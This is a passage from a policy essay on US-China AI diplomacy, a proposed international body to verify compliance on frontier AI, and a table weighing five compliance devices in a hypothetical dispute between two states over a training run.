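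Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States described the understanding on human control of military decisions and the "joint guardrails" mentioned earlier. Published reports of the meeting do not describe a session of the new dialogue, a definition of an incident or any notification times.

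The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, so the details may still come. Earlier efforts are not very encouraging. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before the American government changed in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the rivalry over chips and military uses leaves any such talks vulnerable to suspicion about the other side's motives.

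China has also objected to crisis channels in principle. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that Chinese officers told her such measures would encourage the United States to take more risks. This objection has some merit, because a government that expects to explain an accident by telephone may be less careful to avoid one. A channel is also useless if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

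The channel would do little about a deliberate violation, because B would not want to report itself. It might even slow A down if B used it to send a series of plausible explanations while the run continued.

### A body that could verify compliance

A channel between two governments also gives other states no way to judge what either says. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 22 leaders' appeal for a body that could verify compliance. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

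The leaders also want companies to test models before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. If governments made this compulsory, outsiders would see a model before its deployment deadline, but its developer could already have copied the weights. The leaders also propose convening states once a model has crossed a capability threshold. That would happen even later, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that experts might disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

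Such a body could make A's evidence believable to others, as the IAEA can in nuclear disputes. But it would need the cooperation of the United States and China, and neither signed. It would also take time to build. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

The table applies the five devices to the original dispute between A and B, and assumes that B's chips are at declared sites.

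| Device | Delay removed | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Detection falls from 40 days to about 3; may also replace the 25-day inspection | Exposes secrets and possible targets |
| Chips that need permission | Response falls from 20 days to 1 or less | Blackmail, stolen keys and stops on slight suspicion |
| Limits on chips | None, but halving B's stock doubles its 120-day run to 240 | Hidden chips become more valuable |
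| Automatic standstill | None, but B's run stops for the 90 days of the procedure | False complaints, or a pause that never ends |
| Incident channel | Up to 10 days of clarification, mainly after accidents | False reassurance and more risk-taking |
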